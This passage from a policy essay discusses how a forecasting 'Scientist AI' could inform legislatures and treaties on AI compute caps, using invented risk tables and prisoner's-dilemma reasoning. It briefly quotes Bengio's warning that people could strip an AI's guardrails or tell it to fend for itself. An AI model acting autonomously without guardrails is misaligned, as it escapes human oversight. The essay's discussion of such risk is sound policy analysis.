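Politicians could also use a predictor's forecasts to hide their real reasons for a vote. In Iowa, the Republican chair of the state House's judiciary committee complained that racial-impact statements gave political cover to members who opposed a bill for other reasons. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes surveys in Britain and Japan in which people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly opposed to handing it democratic decisions.

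Budget offices leave decisions to legislators. CBO's *Cost Estimates* describes the estimates as advisory only and leaves enforcement of budget rules to Congress's committees. A Scientist AI's predictor could not recommend a cap either, since "Congress should cap compute" isn't a valid question for it. Publishing a separate forecast for every option, instead of a single figure, may even make responsibility clearer, because voters can see that a member chose the riskier option and ask her why.

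### Developers who ignore the forecasts

Bengio accepts that a safe predictor doesn't stop anyone else from building dangerous agents. He told Wiblin that "technical safety is not sufficient", because someone could remove an AI's guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself. He therefore wants international agreements as well as better technology.

A policy forecast can affect rival developers only through what governments do with it, so a legislature needs separate forecasts for acting alone and for acting with other countries. Suppose two countries are each considering a cap, and each would lose 3% as much from adopting it as from a disaster. Here are two invented sets of forecasts.

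| Caps in force | Risk of disaster, first set | Risk of disaster, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 8% | 8% |
| One country | 5.5% | 6% |
| Both countries | 3% | 2% |

A legislator who saw only the forecast for her own country's cap would reject it under either set, because its cost of 3 exceeds the 2.5 or 2 points of risk it removes. A joint cap removes 5 or 6 points, so it is clearly worth having.

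The two sets imply different treaties. Under the first, a government's own cap always removes only 2.5 points, so each government does better without one whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, Bengio's term for the race between companies and between countries, and a treaty would need penalties for cheating. Under the second, a government that expects the other to have a cap gains 4 points by adding its own, so reliable inspections might be enough.

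A legislature could also pass a cap that applies only while the other country has one. The other government would then have to choose between two caps and none. Under the first set of figures, it would prefer two, because a 3% risk plus a 3% cost is less than an 8% risk. The plan depends on each government being able to check what the other is doing, and a forecast should include the chance that one cheats undetected.

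The simplest version of Bengio's treaty would change these calculations. Countries would agree to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily, and to share its benefits. If a country knew that falling behind wouldn't leave it poor or under another's control, it would give up less by accepting a cap. If what it gave up fell from 3% to 2% of the loss, each government in the first set would want a cap even if the other had none. A forecaster should therefore treat caps with and without these promises as separate options.

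Yoshua Bengio argued in a Transformer interview (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that an agreement is in countries' rational interest because each wants the other to follow some rules, and he compared it to managing nuclear risks. Forecasts could help a government see that interest, but only if it trusted the predictor. Dutch parties that distrust CPB's models don't take part in its analyses, and a government could likewise refuse to use a predictor built by a rival. To avoid this, each side could run its own copy of the predictor on a dataset that both had inspected, and they could negotiate over the assumptions where their forecasts differed.
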